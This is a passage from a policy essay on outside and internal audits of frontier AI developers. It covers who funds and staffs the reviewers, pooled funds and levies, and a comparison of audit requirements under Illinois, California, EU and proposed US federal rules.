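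After an outside review, internal auditors could track the recommendations and ask for proof that staff had completed each one. They could re-run the reviewers' attacks on every new model, check that the filters cover each new product, and tell the reviewers when a condition of their certificate no longer holds. They could check models at every release and audit governance yearly, since Gomez and colleagues also favour different frequencies for different subjects.

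A developer can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm to do everything, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues prefer the combination because the company can keep its most sensitive information in-house while getting some outside judgement. Internal auditors pose less of a security risk, but the company controls their careers. Reporting to the board protects them only if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive.

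Internal audit can't replace outside review, because the public has no more reason to trust a developer's own auditors than its other staff. But it could make outside reviews cheaper. Reviewers could repeat a random sample of the internal team's checks, much as the backcheckers did in Gujarat, and spend the rest of their time on new questions.

### Can the reviewers keep going?

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Commitments and contributions aren't quite comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, more than METR received in contributions that year.

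METR now seems to be limited more by staff than by money. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. If METR did only reviews of that size, it could complete at most 25 a year. Brundage and colleagues give $1 million as the lowest price for an audit at their second level. At that price, $71 million would pay for 71 reviews, which would take METR nearly three years.

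Hiring is difficult because few people know both AI and auditing, and developers make lucrative offers to those who do (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI founder Miles Brundage suggests teams that combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, out of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The funders it named include foundations, investors and a specialist AI insurer, but no leading AI developer. It has also taken donations from current and former employees of those developers, though not from executives. Kahn mentions no general rule against taking money from the companies. Such a rule is less pressing for AVERI than for METR because AVERI studies and promotes auditing but doesn't audit anyone.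 Its donors may still care what the standards require. The insurer, for example, writes standards, and auditors could be paid to check compliance with them.

Some reviewers sell their services rather than rely on donors. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Such a company can grow this way, but it has to keep customers and investors happy.

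A reviewer could also lose its access through a security failure. In 2026, METR disclosed two incidents. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If they had stolen a developer's secrets, other developers would have had good reason to stop sharing information with METR.

### Who should pay?

Anthropic pays Faculty itself, but says that in the long term money should come from "pooled or government sources". Koivula and Tlaie offer the best-developed proposal for a pool, a fund that AI companies would pay into. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, collect the first contributions. The fund would decide who qualifies as a reviewer and move reviewers to a different company after a set period.

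Competition law is one obstacle, since regulators may be suspicious when rivals pool resources. Koivula and Tlaie think having an independent nonprofit run the fund would help. A harder problem is that a company could stop contributing after a bad report, which would hurt every reviewer the fund supports. Contributions would also fall whenever the companies cut their investment. And if one fund pays for most reviews, a reviewer who falls out with its managers has few other sources of funding.

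A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its new AI law, but the charge doesn't cover audits, so developers still choose and pay their own auditors. Extending the levy to audits would need new legislation, and the handful of companies expecting large charges would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

Governments could also pay for reviews from general taxation, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. This removes the developers' financial influence but makes the work depend on politics. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a government that trusts developers to police themselves may pay for little outside checking.

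Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, wants the government to license reviewers even if developers pay them. He told CNBC that reviewers who depend on the big developers for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence gives a reviewer something to lose, but certification didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. An independent fund that collects a levy and picks the reviewers fits that evidence best, though nobody has tried this with AI developers.

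### What obliges developers to continue?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to companies that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). California passed two laws in September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) and was still with a House committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

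| Text | Must the developer have a review? | Standards for reviewers | Follow-up on findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Competence; no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse; a fee that doesn't depend on the result | Auditors give any recommendations; no duty to act on them | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| California SB 813 | No | The state sets criteria for approved verifiers by 2028 | None | The criteria, but not the audits |
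| California AB 1405 | No | Registration from 2029; no auditing of one's own work | Auditors suggest remedies where appropriate; no duty to act on them | None; the report goes to the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | In some cases, if it has signed | Guidance on testers' access and time | The board receives the company's assessments of its risk management | Not part of the duty to inform the board |
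| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | As in Illinois, plus government licences for those who assess the biggest developers | Licensed verifiers need a procedure for prescribing corrections and checking them | Summary and redacted compliance audit within 30 days |
| White House accord | No, but it encourages one | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy | Its outside trustees can request one | The trustees approve the reviewers | None known | None known |

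Illinois can enforce some audit findings indirectly. Its attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. An auditor's report of a breach would be useful evidence. But a developer that follows its framework can ignore any suggestions for improving it.

The law also doesn't define a "financial interest". Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire would presumably bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. It is less clear whether a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture counts.

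California weakened both of its laws as they went through the legislature. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified their model. Under the final text, a court can take an audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This is probably an improvement, because this defence would have given developers a strong reason to choose lenient certifiers. The change to AB 1405 is harder to defend. It originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but now they only have to wait until their work on the audit is over.

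Following the European code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how the company manages its most serious risks, and must report the results to the board. An internal audit team could do this. Kahn adds that developers of the riskiest models must give outside evaluators free access.

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. It would give compliance auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), while Illinois's law mentions only materials. Access to personnel would matter at a company like OpenAI, which has limited the staff that Apollo can talk to. The biggest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their safeguards are good enough, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*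 (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists the thresholds for this group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, according to BillTrack50, so Illinois's audits might never begin in their current form.

The accord and Anthropic's policy offer the least assurance that the benefits will last. No court can enforce the accord, which President Trump calls "morally binding", and Anthropic can rewrite its own policy.

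### Access or form-filling?

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that safety shouldn't depend on companies volunteering information. (Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act.) They write that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. This is right about Anthropic's incidents, which nobody had detected at the time, but less convincing about OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own. A yearly compliance audit might also have missed Anthropic's incidents.

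The better argument for a legal duty is that it prevents a developer from ending outside review. Under the Illinois law, a company that dislikes this year's report must still have an audit next year. But it can hire a different auditor, so the law protects outside access in general but not the auditor who wrote the harsh report.

The opposing worry is that compulsory reviews will turn into paperwork. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She was criticizing a draft, and businesses have an interest in avoiding audits, but the lack of standards is a real problem. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI safety. An auditor without clear standards may check whatever is easiest, such as whether a policy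 exists and a manager signed it.

Compliance audits also give developers a reason to promise less. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will probably prefer "we will consider further testing" to "we will test every model for four weeks". Illinois makes developers publish a justification for any important change to the framework, which may discourage some of this. Its law uses revenue and computing power, rather than companies' own judgement, to decide which companies it covers, and so avoids one weakness of New York City's hiring law.

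Compulsory audits could also take reviewers away from more useful work. If METR's staff spent 2028 confirming that developers had followed their own procedures, they would have less time to investigate accidents or test monitoring systems by attacking them. Accounting firms could do much of the compliance work if they hired some AI specialists.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the problem because it covers whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows its own rules. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it leaves the technical methods to licensed verifiers, who can update them faster than Congress can change a law. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended a sufficient fix,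 and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report flaws in writing, but also a reason to list every flaw they can imagine. Regulators would therefore need to check whether a verifier had marked the important ones as urgent.

On balance, legal duties seem worth having, because voluntary programmes can't guarantee access or publication. But Gujarat required audits long before auditors reported honestly, so a law also has to address who chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois could easily improve its law further by requiring developers to justify any recommendation they reject, as the European Union does for large online platforms. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, which leaves time to add this requirement.
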